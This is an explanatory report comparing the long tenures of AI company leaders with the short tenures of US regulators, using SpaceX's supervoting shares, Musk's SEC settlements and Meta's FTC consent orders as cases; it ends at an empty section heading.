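# Long-Tenured AI Executives and Short-Tenured Regulators

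## How long AI executives and their regulators stay in office

Founders or co-founders run Meta, SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Three of these five leaders have been in charge for sixteen years or more. The US officials who investigate such companies, write rules for them and test their products usually leave within two to four years, and some leave within months. Much of what governments ask of the companies takes longer than these officials stay in office. A lawsuit over competition can run for five years, and a settlement can bind a company for twenty.

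It is unclear whether this difference in tenure affects outcomes. Agencies have permanent staff and written records, elections are supposed to change who regulates, and a long-serving chief executive may be easier to hold to a promise than a new one.

### Who stays and who leaves

The government of the day chooses political appointees, who normally leave office with it. Career officials are permanent civil servants whose posts do not depend on who holds office. The US federal government has about 4,000 political appointees, some 1,340 of whom need the Senate's approval, according to Lewis (2024), a political scientist at Vanderbilt University. Other developed democracies have between a few dozen and a few hundred. Appointees hold the top posts, so they generally decide whether to sue a company or settle with it, while the career officials under them do most of the work.

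Estimates of how long appointees last depend on whom the researcher counts. O'Connell (2020), in *Actings*, built a database of cabinet secretaries from 1981 to January 2020 and calculated their average days in office under each president. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, studied a wider group of senior Senate-confirmed posts in *Political Appointees* (1994) but excluded those with a fixed term. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Agencies in Transition* (2009) gives an average of 3.3 years for Senate-confirmed appointees, and a lower figure for time in a single post at an executive department. The lower figure is more useful here because an official who moves to another department no longer handles the same cases.

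The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, matters a good deal to technology companies. Its *Commissioners and Chairmen of the Federal Trade Commission* (2012) lists the dates each chair served. For career officials, the closest regular measure is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2026* (2026), a survey that groups all federal employees together.

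| Person or post | Tenure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | 24 years so far | Chief executive since 2002; founded xAI in 2023 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 22 years so far | In charge since 2004 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 16 years so far | Head of DeepMind since 2010, and of the merged Google DeepMind since 2023 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 7 years so far | Chief executive since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023 |
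| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 5 years so far | Chief executive since 2021 |
| Confirmed cabinet secretaries | 2.7 to 3.9 years (mean, by president) | Reagan to Obama; O'Connell |
| Senate-confirmed appointees without a fixed term | 2.1 years (median) | 1981 to 1991; GAO |
| Appointees in a single post at an executive department | 2.8 years (mean) | As of 2009; National Academy of Public Administration |
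| Chairs of the FTC | 2.7 years (mean) | 14 chairs, September 1970 to March 2009, from dates given by the FTC |
| Federal employees, mostly career officials | 7.0 years so far (median) | January 2026; Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The table's two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because the executives' tenures are still growing, whereas most of the appointees have already left office. Listing only current heads also favours those who stay, since a founder who left in 2015 does not appear. The gap is small for the two newest heads. Robert Pitofsky chaired the FTC for just over six years, which is longer than Amodei has led Anthropic so far and less than two years short of Altman's time at OpenAI. Describing the tenures at OpenAI and Anthropic as long is therefore partly a forecast, whereas the heads of Meta, SpaceX and DeepMind have already served long tenures.

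Turnover in government has risen since January 2025. *Quiet Chaos*, by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, reports that 27 Senate-confirmed officials had left the cabinet departments by mid-July 2026. The average at the same point under George W. Bush, Obama and Biden was about four. The 27 officials had served eight months on average, after waiting nearly five months for confirmation. The eight-month average excludes the nearly nine in ten appointees who were still in office, so it does not represent the normal tenure in this administration.

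The Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* counts 934 departures over the same 18 months among lower-ranking appointees, who don't need Senate confirmation. Of those who left, 45 percent had served less than a year. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, lost 32.4 percent of its appointees at this level, the highest rate of any cabinet department.

Career officials stay longer, with a median tenure of 7.0 years in the federal government compared with 3.9 in the private sector. But the federal median can rise even as an agency loses institutional knowledge. The Pew Research Center counted 348,219 people who left federal employment in 2025, and found that the administration's job cuts fell disproportionately on younger and less experienced workers. Removing junior staff raises the median without giving anyone more experience. The Partnership for Public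 Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership* reports that the most senior career ranks also shrank, by 30 percent in the first year of Trump's second term.

### How a gap in tenure could matter

The most direct way for a company to take advantage of a regulator's shorter tenure is to delay. A company under investigation can contest demands for documents, appeal against rulings and negotiate slowly. If the official behind the case leaves in the meantime, the successor may drop it, settle it for a small sum or neglect it. Delay makes sense only if the company expects the next official to be more lenient and its own head is secure enough to bear the legal costs and uncertainty until then. A founder whom shareholders cannot remove can do this more easily.

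The company may also gain from the time between one official and the next. *Let's Get It Started*, O'Connell's report for the incoming Obama administration, found that Senate-confirmed posts in executive agencies had no confirmed appointee 25 percent of the time over five administrations. Acting officials filled some of these vacancies. O'Connell writes that they generally lack the authority to direct career staff, because nobody sees them as having the president's backing, and that they hesitate to start anything the eventual appointee might not support.

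It is hard to prove that a company deliberately waited out an official, because slow courts, a weak case or an election that the company did nothing to influence could all produce the same sequence of events. Better evidence would be an internal document showing that the company chose to delay, or a series of requests for more time that stopped once the official had left.

A gap in tenure can also help a company that does nothing, because a new agency head has to learn what the agency already knows from its past work. This institutional memory is held in staff, records and routines. The new head needs to find out why a predecessor accepted one remedy and rejected another, which of the company's earlier assurances proved wrong, and which staff know the technology. The company's executive may have been there throughout.

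Lewis similarly writes that turnover makes agencies spend more time bringing in new leaders and change priorities more quickly, and that it gives them bosses who focus on short-term results because they expect to be gone in two or three years. Lewis asks readers to imagine Apple or Google dismissing all their top executives every four years. Many of the newcomers also have to learn how government works. The Partnership for Public Service found that, across the last three administrations, roughly 70 percent of the lower-level appointees who arrived in a president's first 18 months had never worked in the federal government.

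Career officials are supposed to provide continuity between appointed leaders, and sometimes they do it well. When the director of the federal firearms bureau stepped down in April 2015, the career deputy, Thomas Brandon, became acting director. When the legal time limit on acting service ran out, he gave up the title but kept doing the job under delegated authority for the rest of Obama's term and more than two years of Trump's. According to O'Connell, the White House preferred this to a confirmation fight. A list of confirmed directors would show a vacancy lasting years, but the same person ran the agency under two presidents of different parties.

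Career officials can provide continuity between agency leaders only while they remain in government. In 2026 GAO reported that 57 percent of the people who had left the government's central personnel office since December 2024 had eleven or more years of service.

An agency can also lose the officials who understood what a company promised. When an agency and a company agree a consent order (a binding settlement whose obligations the agency can enforce for years afterwards), they write the obligations down, but no text covers everything. The officials who negotiated the order know what a vague phrase was meant to prevent. After ten years, the company's chief executive may be the only person from the negotiation still in post, which leaves the agency poorly placed to challenge the company's reading of the phrase.

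A company's voluntary promises face the same risk from its own staff turnover. The head who announced a safety policy may stay while the staff who drafted it, and who remember what its thresholds were for, leave. Economists call the general problem one of credible commitment, meaning how to make a promise that whoever is in charge later would be worse off breaking.

The movement of people between government and the industries it oversees, known as the revolving door, can make any of this better or worse. An official who joins the company knows how the agency saw the case. An engineer who leaves a company for an agency brings knowledge that the agency might struggle to get otherwise.

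### The odds that the same official is still there

For a rough estimate, suppose agency heads leave at a constant rate, so that someone five years into the job is as likely to leave next month as someone who started yesterday. If mean tenure is m years, the chance of leaving in any short interval is its length in years divided by m. If a period of T years is divided into n equal intervals, the chance of staying through all of them is (1 − T/(nm))^n, which approaches exp(−T/m) as n grows.

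The FTC filed its monopoly suit against Facebook in December 2020, and the court ruled in November 2025, about 4.9 years later. If T = 4.9 and agency heads have a mean tenure of m = 2.5 years, the chance that the person who opened such a case would still be running the agency when it ended is exp(−4.9/2.5), or about 14 percent. For a company head from a group with a mean tenure of 15 years, the chance of still being in office would be 72 percent.

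The 2.5-year mean is illustrative. No source gives it for AI regulators, and most of the sourced figures are a little higher. The National Academy of Public Administration's 2.8 years gives a 17 percent chance. GAO's 2.1 years is a median, which corresponds to a mean of about 3.0 and a 20 percent chance if the departure rate is constant. The longest average for cabinet secretaries, 3.9 years under Clinton, gives 28 percent. All of these chances are well below a founder's.

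The model's weaker part is its assumption of a constant rate, which can be roughly checked against the FTC's record. Two of the 14 chairs between 1970 and 2009, Janet Steiger and Pitofsky, stayed longer than 4.9 years, and that share, 14 percent, is close to the model's estimate. But cases seldom open on a chair's first day. For a date picked at random from those 38 years, the chance that the same person still held the chair 4.9 years later was only about 5 percent, because the date would have to fall in the first nine months of Steiger's term or the first fifteen of Pitofsky's. The model gives the same probability whether a case opens on a chair's first day or midway through the term, so it overestimates the chance that a chair already midway through a term will stay another 4.9 years.

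Departures of political appointees cluster around elections. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Second term turnover of Bush, Obama political appointees* puts turnover among Senate-confirmed appointees in the year after re-election at 38 percent for Bush and 28 percent for Obama, about double the highest year of each president's first term. Turnover is also high in year three. Under the last four administrations, it was two to six times the rate of the first two years combined, according to the Partnership for Public Service.

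Because departures cluster, having several appointees who know a case also gives less protection against losing that knowledge. If three such appointees left independently, the chance that at least one remained after 4.9 years would be 37 percent on the same assumptions, but a change of president tends to remove all three at once.

### The case for turnover, and for founders who stay

Elections change agencies partly because regulators leave with the president who chose them. Lewis reports near-consensus among scholars that having more appointees lets presidents move policy towards what they want, and accepts that some appointees are necessary for both good performance and accountability. The same research finds that programmes run by appointees get lower management scores than comparable ones run by career officials, even after adjusting for differences between the programmes. Any single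 case is hard to judge, because when a new chair drops a lawsuit, outsiders cannot tell whether the chair read the file and acted on the election's mandate or dropped the suit because nobody left at the agency could explain it.

Tenure also varies within government. *Appointee Confirmation and Tenure* (Dull, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) covers 2,300 Senate-confirmed appointees from 1989 to 2009. Tenures were longer among agency heads, in posts with protection against removal, and in agencies with more professional staff. *Proponents, Caretakers, and the Dynamics of Administrative Leadership Turnover* (Krause and Byers, 2023) covers 860 appointments from Carter to George W. Bush. Appointees loyal to the president stayed longer in agencies that were among the president's policy priorities and left other agencies sooner. If that pattern still holds, a president who cares about AI may keep AI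 officials for longer than the averages suggest, but both datasets end by 2009 and can't confirm this.

Supporters of founder control say that founders need shelter from short-term market pressure, while critics say that concentrated power weakens accountability (Reuters, *From Meta to SpaceX*, 2026). The same debate applies to companies' promises. A chief executive who expects to be in office in ten years will face the same agencies and courts again and cannot blame a predecessor for what the company said, but that security also makes the executive unlikely to be removed for breaking a promise. In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (2026), Adams and Ferreira similarly argue that any arrangement that protects founders whose vision for their company is right will also protect those whose vision is mistaken. They also found no evidence that chief executives stay longer at companies with unequal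 voting shares.

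## SpaceX and the supervoting share

SpaceX went public in June 2026. It raised more than $85 billion, according to Adams and Ferreira, in what was then the largest initial public offering on record. It had bought xAI four months earlier, so investors got a stake in an AI developer as well as a rocket company. They got very little say over either, because Elon Musk kept 82.3 percent of the votes, and the company's charter lets shareholders remove him only through a vote that he controls.

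### How Musk keeps control

A dual-class company has two or more classes of shares with unequal votes. The ordinary shares SpaceX sold to the public carry one vote each, while Musk and a few other insiders hold supervoting shares that carry ten votes each.

Suppose one person owns a fraction b of a company's shares, all of them supvervoting shares with ten votes each, and everyone else owns ordinary shares with one vote each. That person's fraction of the votes is 10b/(10b + 1 − b), or 10b/(9b + 1). Setting this equal to one half gives 20b = 9b + 1, so b = 1/11. About 9 percent of the shares is enough for half the votes, and 20 percent of the shares gives 71 percent of them.

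Musk owns far more than one-eleventh of SpaceX. The table uses the share counts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the flotation, and includes about 83 million extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. SpaceX (2026) later announced that the banks had exercised the option in full.

| | Ordinary shares (Class A) | Supervoting shares (Class B) | Total |
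|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 7.46 billion | 5.70 billion | 13.16 billion |
| All votes | 7.46 billion | 56.96 billion | 64.42 billion |
| Musk's shares | 0.85 billion | 5.22 billion | 6.07 billion (46.1%) |
| Musk's votes | 0.85 billion | 52.19 billion | 53.04 billion (82.3%) |

Press figures for Musk's share of the vote range from about 80 to 85 percent, partly because the prospectus contains several different figures. Its headline figure of 82.4 percent leaves out the banks' extra shares. Another table lists him at 85.1 percent before the flotation and 84.4 percent after it, but includes 350 million supervoting shares he could acquire by exercising options.

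Musk can already vote 1.3 billion supervoting shares that he has not yet earned, which carry about a fifth of all votes in SpaceX. He earns most of them only if the company reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market value and on building enormous data centres away from Earth.

Musk has 82 percent of the votes, enough to choose the whole board without any special protection. Even so, under the charter, only a majority of the supervoting shares, voting separately, can remove him as a director, as chairman or as chief executive, and he holds 91.6 percent of those shares. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), a group of fund overseers complained that "as a mathematical matter" he could be fired only if he voted against himself. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance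 control* points out that at most companies with dual-class shares, the board keeps the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, even if the founder could block it in practice.

Holders of the supervoting shares also elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, currently five of eight. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that this right would last as long as a single supervoting share existed.

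Musk could sell most of his stake and still be protected from removal. A supervoting share becomes an ordinary one when its owner sells it to an outsider, but the removal vote counts only the supervoting shares that are left, and everyone else together holds fewer than half a billion of those. If Musk sold every share he has already earned and the other holders kept theirs, his unearned shares would still make up 73 percent of the supervoting class, and he would have about 45 percent of the votes in the company as a whole. He would also still choose five of the eight directors.

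The extra votes could also outlast Musk, because supervoting shares do not become ordinary shares when they are transferred to family members or, in some cases, for succession planning. The clause on removal, however, protects only Musk.

### Whether supervoting shares lengthen tenure

Adams and Ferreira found that about 10 percent of companies going public in the United States had shares with unequal votes in 2000, and about 35 percent did in 2025. If such shares generally kept chief executives in office, the tenure gap between companies and regulators would widen as more companies adopted them.

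*CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) was the first systematic test. It identified 79 venture-backed US companies that went public between 2002 and 2020 and had given supervoting shares to insiders. It matched each one to two companies with a single class of shares and a similar size, employment, industry and IPO year, then tracked the chief executives until July 2025.

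Many of those chief executives were still in office when the study ended. Leaving them out would make tenures look too short, and so would treating July 2025 as the date they left. Aran and colleagues used a method from medical research, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts these people as staying for as long as the data run and then drops them from the calculation. If d of the n chief executives still in the calculation leave at some point, the chance of staying past that point is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these chances up to any given time gives the probability of lasting that long.

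The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after the IPO at companies with supervoting shares and 4.4 years at the others. Aran and colleagues found that the whole difference came from chief executives who left because a buyer took over the company, or because it closed or left the stock exchange. Buyers acquired 32 percent of the companies with a single share class and 16 percent of those with supervoting shares. The annual chance of an ordinary replacement, in which the chief executive resigned or lost the board's support, was between 7 and 8 percent in both groups.

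Chief executives also lost their jobs over poor results about as often at companies with supervoting shares as at those without. Aran and colleagues estimate that 66 percent of departures at companies with supervoting shares would not have happened if the company had performed well, compared with 59 percent at the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The chief executive's own voting power made no detectable difference.

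Adams and Ferreira found that chief executives did not serve longer at dual-class companies, using a much larger sample of about 3,300 flotations from 2000 to 2025, 466 of them dual-class. Over the ten years after flotation, a chief executive could expect to serve 6.24 years at a dual-class company and 6.53 years at a single-class one. For founders who were chief executives, the difference was seven weeks. The result depends somewhat on the method. Among companies that went public by 2015, simple averages show longer tenure at the dual-class ones.

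The two studies conflict less than their headline numbers suggest, because they treat takeovers differently. Aran and colleagues count a takeover as the end of a tenure, while Adams and Ferreira generally stop following the company after one without recording a departure. Adams and Ferreira's figures are therefore closest to Aran and colleagues' figures for ordinary replacements, where neither study found a difference.

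For a regulator, though, a takeover matters as much as a resignation, since either one changes who runs the company. The gap of 1.2 years is therefore relevant even if takeovers explain all of it. The supervoting shares may not cause the gap, because founders with enough bargaining power to demand extra votes may differ in other ways, and matching can only correct for differences that researchers can observe. The gap also has little bearing on SpaceX, which went public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, because hardly anyone could buy a company of that size whatever its share structure.

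Founders with supervoting shares can still lose their jobs. Earlier work by Aran and Pollman describes how Peloton, Pinterest and Blue Apron each replaced a founding chief executive who held such shares. Lyft's two founders had 20 votes a share and about 48 percent of the votes after the company went public in 2019. The Council of Institutional Investors warned that they would govern "as supreme monarchs in perpetuity". Four years later one of them, Logan Green, stepped down as chief executive and an outsider took over.

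These cases show that extra votes don't guarantee a long tenure. But Lyft's founders held slightly less than a majority of the votes, whereas Musk holds a large majority and also has the removal clause. Neither statistical study tests a clause like that. The studies also provide little evidence about founders who last for decades, because there are few of them. Adams and Ferreira could confirm only 21 founders who were still chief executive eleven years after their companies went public with dual-class shares, and eight after fifteen years.

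In Adams and Ferreira's data, founders served 1.12 years longer than other chief executives over the first decade. Musk, who founded SpaceX, fits this pattern, having already run the company for 24 years when the public first bought its shares. His supervoting shares may have more effect on how long he stays from now on.

### The argument over founder control

Goshen and Hamdani (2016) give the best-known defence of founder control, based on what they call idiosyncratic vision. A founder may see value in a plan but be unable to prove it to investors, who may lose patience halfway through and replace the founder or sell the company. Control lets the founder pursue the plan until the results are known. In exchange, the founder accepts a smaller or riskier return, and if the plan works, the other shareholders profit too.

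Musk has made a similar case about Tesla, which has a single class of shares. Adams and Ferreira quote him as saying he was not comfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted" on the advice of firms that tell investors how to vote.

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) accept that founder control may have benefits but object to making it permanent. The best person to run a company when it went public may not be the best person twenty years later, and if the founder's control has no end date, nobody else can replace them. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that Lyft's founders could have kept control for five or six decades.

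They also worry about founders who control a company while owning little of it. Suppose a founder owns one-eleventh of the shares and can make a decision worth $10 million to the founder personally. The founder gains as long as the decision costs the company less than $110 million, because other shareholders bear ten-elevenths of the loss. The problem is currently smaller at SpaceX, where Adams and Ferreira put Musk's claim on the company's profits at about 42 percent. At that level, he would lose money on the same decision if it cost the company more than about $24 million. The problem would grow if Musk sold shares, which he can do without losing his position.

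Adams and Ferreira describe a more surprising defence, from a model by Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015), in which unequal votes make it easier to replace a controlling shareholder. Normally, a more capable outsider has to buy a large block of shares from the person in control, who knows more about the company's value and may hold out for too high a price. If votes are separate from the claim on profits, fewer shares need to change hands, which leaves less to negotiate. But the model depends on the votes being transferable. An outsider who bought Musk's supervoting shares would receive ordinary ones, so the mechanism would not work well at SpaceX.

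All these arguments concern gains and losses to shareholders. The legal scholar Gregory Shill has argued that dual-class shares also harm society. Investors can make up for a weak vote by paying less for the share, but people outside the company cannot offset harm from its products this way. This argument bears most directly on AI, but it assumes that ordinary shareholders would have restrained the founder. They might instead have removed a chief executive for insisting on a safety test that delayed a product and its revenue. A founder whom nobody can remove could insist on the test without risking the job, but could also drop it.

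### Sunset clauses

The usual compromise in this debate is a sunset clause, which turns supervoting shares into ordinary ones on a set date or after a set event, such as the founder's departure. Bebchuk and Kastiel favour a fixed period that outside shareholders could vote to extend. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, generally recommends voting against directors of dual-class companies unless the company has a sunset clause of seven years or less.

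Research on share prices gives some support to a time limit. Aran and colleagues cite two studies, by Kim and Michaely (2019) and by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), which found that dual-class companies often traded at higher valuations than similar companies soon after going public, but that this advantage tended to fade as the dual-class companies matured.

Fisch and Solomon (2019) reply that a fixed date is arbitrary, since no one can know when a company goes public how long its founder's plan will need. They prefer to tie the end of the extra votes to events. Another objection, which applies to any compulsory limit, is that founders who cannot keep control may sell less of the company to the public or stay private, which would leave outside investors with even less influence.

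Sunset clauses rarely decide when a chief executive leaves. Aran and colleagues found that most chief executives of dual-class companies left well before the date in the clause. Tenures were somewhat shorter at companies with a sunset clause, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clauses are still useful because they are meant for the few founders who stay. A seven-year clause at Facebook, which went public in 2012, would have ended Zuckerberg's extra votes in 2019.

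Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), summarised by Adams and Ferreira, found that founder-controlled companies were substantially less likely than other dual-class companies to adopt sunset clauses based on time or on the size of the founder's stake. SpaceX's prospectus gives no date on which its supervoting shares lose their extra votes. Under a seven-year sunset clause, they would lose them in 2033.

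### Musk and the SEC since 2018

Regulators, as well as shareholders, can restrict a chief executive. In September 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, charged Musk with fraud for posting on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at a specified price and had secured the funding. The SEC alleged that this was false and misleading. Musk and the SEC settled within days, and SEC (2018) announced that Tesla had resolved a separate charge.

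Musk neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the settlement, which a federal court approved that October, he paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years but remained chief executive. He also had to get approval under a Tesla procedure before making certain statements about the company. In April 2019 the parties amended the settlement to clarify which statements needed approval.

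Jay Clayton chaired the SEC when it made this agreement. President Biden's appointee, Gary Gensler, took over in 2021, and President Trump's appointee, Paul Atkins, took over in 2025. Acting chairs served in between.

The settlement stayed in force after the first change of SEC chair, although Musk tried to end it. He argued that the approval rule violated his right to free speech, but Judge Lewis Liman refused to end the settlement in April 2022, saying Musk had agreed to the rule in 2018, The Verge reported. A federal appeals court also ruled against Musk in May 2023, according to Hawkins, an editor at The Verge. SpaceX's prospectus from June 2026, when Atkins was chair, still lists the 2019 amendment as the latest change to the terms.

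A consent order is supposed to achieve roughly this. Once a court had entered the settlement as a judgment, it didn't depend on a new chair knowing why Clayton had agreed to it, and Musk needed a judge's permission to change it. Enforcement is less secure, since each chair can decide whether to take a breach back to court.

A second case went very differently. The SEC alleged that in 2022 Musk waited too long to disclose that he was buying a large stake in Twitter, which kept the price down and saved him $150 million at the expense of the investors who sold to him. In December 2024, while Gensler was still chair, the agency asked for more than $200 million to settle, according to Musk's lawyer (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million Over SEC Twitter Stake Case*, 2026). The SEC sued in January 2025, less than a week before Trump took office.

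In February 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan rejected Musk's attempt to dismiss the case, writing that "a straightforward application of the law" disposed of his arguments (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Musk Loses Attempt to Dismiss SEC Twitter Stake Lawsuit*, 2026). Three months later the SEC settled for $1.5 million, one percent of the $150 million he had allegedly saved. A trust in Musk's name would pay the settlement, and he would not have to give up any of the alleged saving, according to Stempel, Gillison and Prentice (2026).

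Judge Sooknanan asked the SEC to justify the deal. The agency's lawyers replied that the settlement followed almost a year of negotiations, that Musk's side had wanted to pay much less, and that appeals would have been risky and expensive. They added that the agency's counsel had insisted on a seven-figure penalty since talks "began in earnest", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Defends Settlement With Musk After Judge Cites 'Red Flags'* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the judge approved the settlement in July with misgivings, writing that the course of the case had "dramatically changed in May 2026".

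If the SEC's account and that of Musk's lawyer are both right, the agency's demand fell from nine figures to seven between December 2024 and about the middle of 2025, a period in which Trump took office and Atkins replaced Gensler. Agencies often open with a higher demand than they expect to get, and Musk might have won on appeal, but neither point easily explains a reduction of more than 99 percent, especially as the SEC kept to the lower figure after winning the ruling in February.

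Turnover at the top of the SEC therefore probably did change the outcome, but the election caused that turnover. There is no sign that the new leadership had forgotten what the case was about, and the agency's lawyers had just defended the case successfully. The timing is also not evidence that Musk waited for Gensler to leave. The SEC sued almost three years after the share purchases and in the last days of an administration, so Gensler's successors were always going to decide how the case ended.

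Investors can also sue without the SEC. In March 2026 a California jury found that Musk had broken securities law with two statements he made in May 2022 while he was buying Twitter, but cleared him over a third. The plaintiffs represented a class of people who had sold Twitter shares and options that year, and their case did not depend on who chaired the SEC. Musk has challenged the verdict.

SpaceX's shareholders would find it harder to do the same. The company's bylaws require them to bring claims, including those under federal securities law, in a Texas business court or in arbitration. They give up the right to a jury, and they cannot sue as a class unless the company agrees. SpaceX acknowledges in the prospectus that a court might refuse to enforce these terms. If courts enforce them, SpaceX's shareholders will depend more on the SEC than Twitter's did.

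The SEC can also ask a court to bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as a director or officer of any public company. SpaceX's charter cannot take away that power, whoever holds the supervoting shares. In 2018 the SEC settled for Musk stepping down as Tesla's chairman for three years, and no such restriction applies to him now.

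## Meta and the Federal Trade Commission, 2011 to 2026

The FTC has spent most of the past fifteen years investigating Meta, settling with it or suing it. Between the first privacy settlement in November 2011 and the agency's appeal in January 2026, seven people led the FTC, two of them as acting chairs. Mark Zuckerberg ran Meta (called Facebook until 2021) throughout that period, and he controls a majority of its shareholder votes.

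| Date | Event | FTC chair (president) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Facebook agrees to a privacy settlement | Jon Leibowitz (Obama) |
| July to August 2012 | The settlement becomes a final order; the FTC lets Facebook buy Instagram | Jon Leibowitz (Obama) |
| 2014 | The FTC lets Facebook buy WhatsApp | Edith Ramirez (Obama) |
| March 2018 | The FTC confirms a new privacy investigation | Maureen Ohlhausen, acting (Trump) |
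| July 2019 | Facebook agrees to a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order | Joseph Simons (Trump) |
| December 2020 | The FTC sues Facebook for monopolisation | Joseph Simons (Trump) |
| June 2021 | A judge dismisses the first complaint | Lina Khan (Biden) |
| January 2022 | The judge lets an amended complaint proceed | Lina Khan (Biden) |
| May 2023 | The FTC proposes to tighten the privacy order | Lina Khan (Biden) |
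| April to May 2025 | Monopoly trial | Andrew Ferguson (Trump) |
| 18 November 2025 | The judge rules for Meta | Andrew Ferguson (Trump) |
| January 2026 | The FTC appeals | Andrew Ferguson (Trump) |

The other acting chair, Rebecca Slaughter, led the agency from January to June 2021, between Simons and Khan.

### How a consent order works

When the FTC believes a company has broken the law, it can offer to settle instead of going to trial. The company signs an agreement, usually without admitting wrongdoing. The commissioners vote to accept it, the public has 30 days to comment, and the commissioners vote again to make it final. The order usually lasts twenty years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but once an order is in force, a court can impose penalties for violating it.

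In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it or making it public. Facebook paid nothing but agreed to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and to let an outside assessor check its privacy practices every two years for twenty years.

In March 2018, five years after Leibowitz left the FTC, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The FTC opened an investigation under Ohlhausen and finished it under Simons, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. Without the 2012 order, the agency would have had little basis for a penalty. Because the order's terms were in writing, the FTC could enforce them after the people who negotiated them had left.

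The 2019 settlement replaced the 2012 order with a stricter one. Meta must assess the privacy risks of each new or modified product before launching it. A committee of independent directors oversees the privacy programme, and only that committee can dismiss the compliance officers who run it. Zuckerberg must certify to the FTC every quarter that the programme meets the order's requirements, and every year that the company is complying with the order as a whole. If he certifies something false, he personally risks civil and criminal penalties.

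Because Zuckerberg has stayed, he has had to sign every certificate himself, which on that schedule comes to more than twenty since 2020. But the order does not make him liable for the company's breaches. Two of the five commissioners, Slaughter and Rohit Chopra, voted against the settlement, and Slaughter wanted to take both Facebook and Zuckerberg to court.

In principle the order covers Meta's AI products, because the duty to assess privacy risks applies to new products that use people's data. The FTC does not appear to have enforced the order against those products. In September 2025, the agency sought information about how Meta's chatbots affect children and teenagers. It used its general power to demand information for a study, rather than the order, and sent similar demands to OpenAI, xAI and other companies.

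### The attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC, under Khan, accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order and proposed new restrictions. The Record reported that these included a "blanket prohibition" on making money from young users' data and further limits on facial recognition. Meta also could not have launched new products until the outside assessor confirmed that its privacy programme complied. The launch restriction could have delayed Meta's AI releases, and the ban on profiting from minors' data could have covered training models on their posts.

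Federal law lets the FTC reopen its own orders if circumstances have changed or the public interest requires it. Meta argued that only a court could revise this order, because Judge Timothy Kelly had approved the settlement in April 2020 with the FTC's order attached as an exhibit. Kelly disagreed in November 2023, ruling that he had kept no authority over the attached order, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*.

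Meta brought a separate suit arguing that the FTC's procedure was unconstitutional. In March 2024 an appeals court refused to halt the agency's proceeding while that suit continued, finding that none of Meta's five arguments was likely to succeed, Fortune (2024) reported. The FTC did not rule that it had the power to change the order until January 2025, a week before Trump returned to office. Four months later the appeals court held that a district court could consider Meta's challenge after all, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). In November 2026, three and a half years after the FTC proposed the changes, Meta's lawyer was back before a judge, arguing that the court alone had jurisdiction over the settlement, Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported.

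One exchange in this dispute comes close to being an example of the loss of institutional memory that turnover can cause. At a hearing (FTC, 2024), Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya asked why Meta's 2011 consent to later changes should not still apply. Meta's lawyer, James Rouhandeh, answered that the 2012 order contained such a statement and its replacement did not, and that "one has to assume that that is intentional". Of the five commissioners then in office, only Slaughter had served in 2019, and she had voted against the settlement, so none of the three who approved the wording was there to explain the omission.

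It probably made little difference. The FTC's lawyers had already argued in *Complaint Counsel's Reply to Legal Issues Raised in Respondent Meta Platforms, Inc.'s* (2024) that reopening an order does not require the company's consent. If they are right, it doesn't matter why the sentence disappeared. Otherwise, a judge will rely mainly on the text and the statute, not on a former commissioner's memory.

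Turnover can hurt the company as well. Meta paid $5 billion in a settlement it reached under one chair, and Khan, the next confirmed chair, tried to add to its terms three years after a court had approved them. If every new chair can rewrite a settlement, the government's commitments are less credible and companies have less reason to settle. In an April 2026 filing quoted in MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026), Trump's officials defended what Khan had started, arguing that Meta "negotiated the 2020 settlement against a statutory backdrop" that allowed changes.

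Judges can also stop an agency's new leadership from giving up an old order. In September 2026 a judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier FTC consent order against TikTok, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

State officials have got further than the FTC on harm to young users. A group of states sued Meta in October 2023, five months after the FTC's proposal. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that a federal judge had approved a $17.1 billion deal between Meta and 29 states by August 2026.

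### Why Meta won the monopoly case

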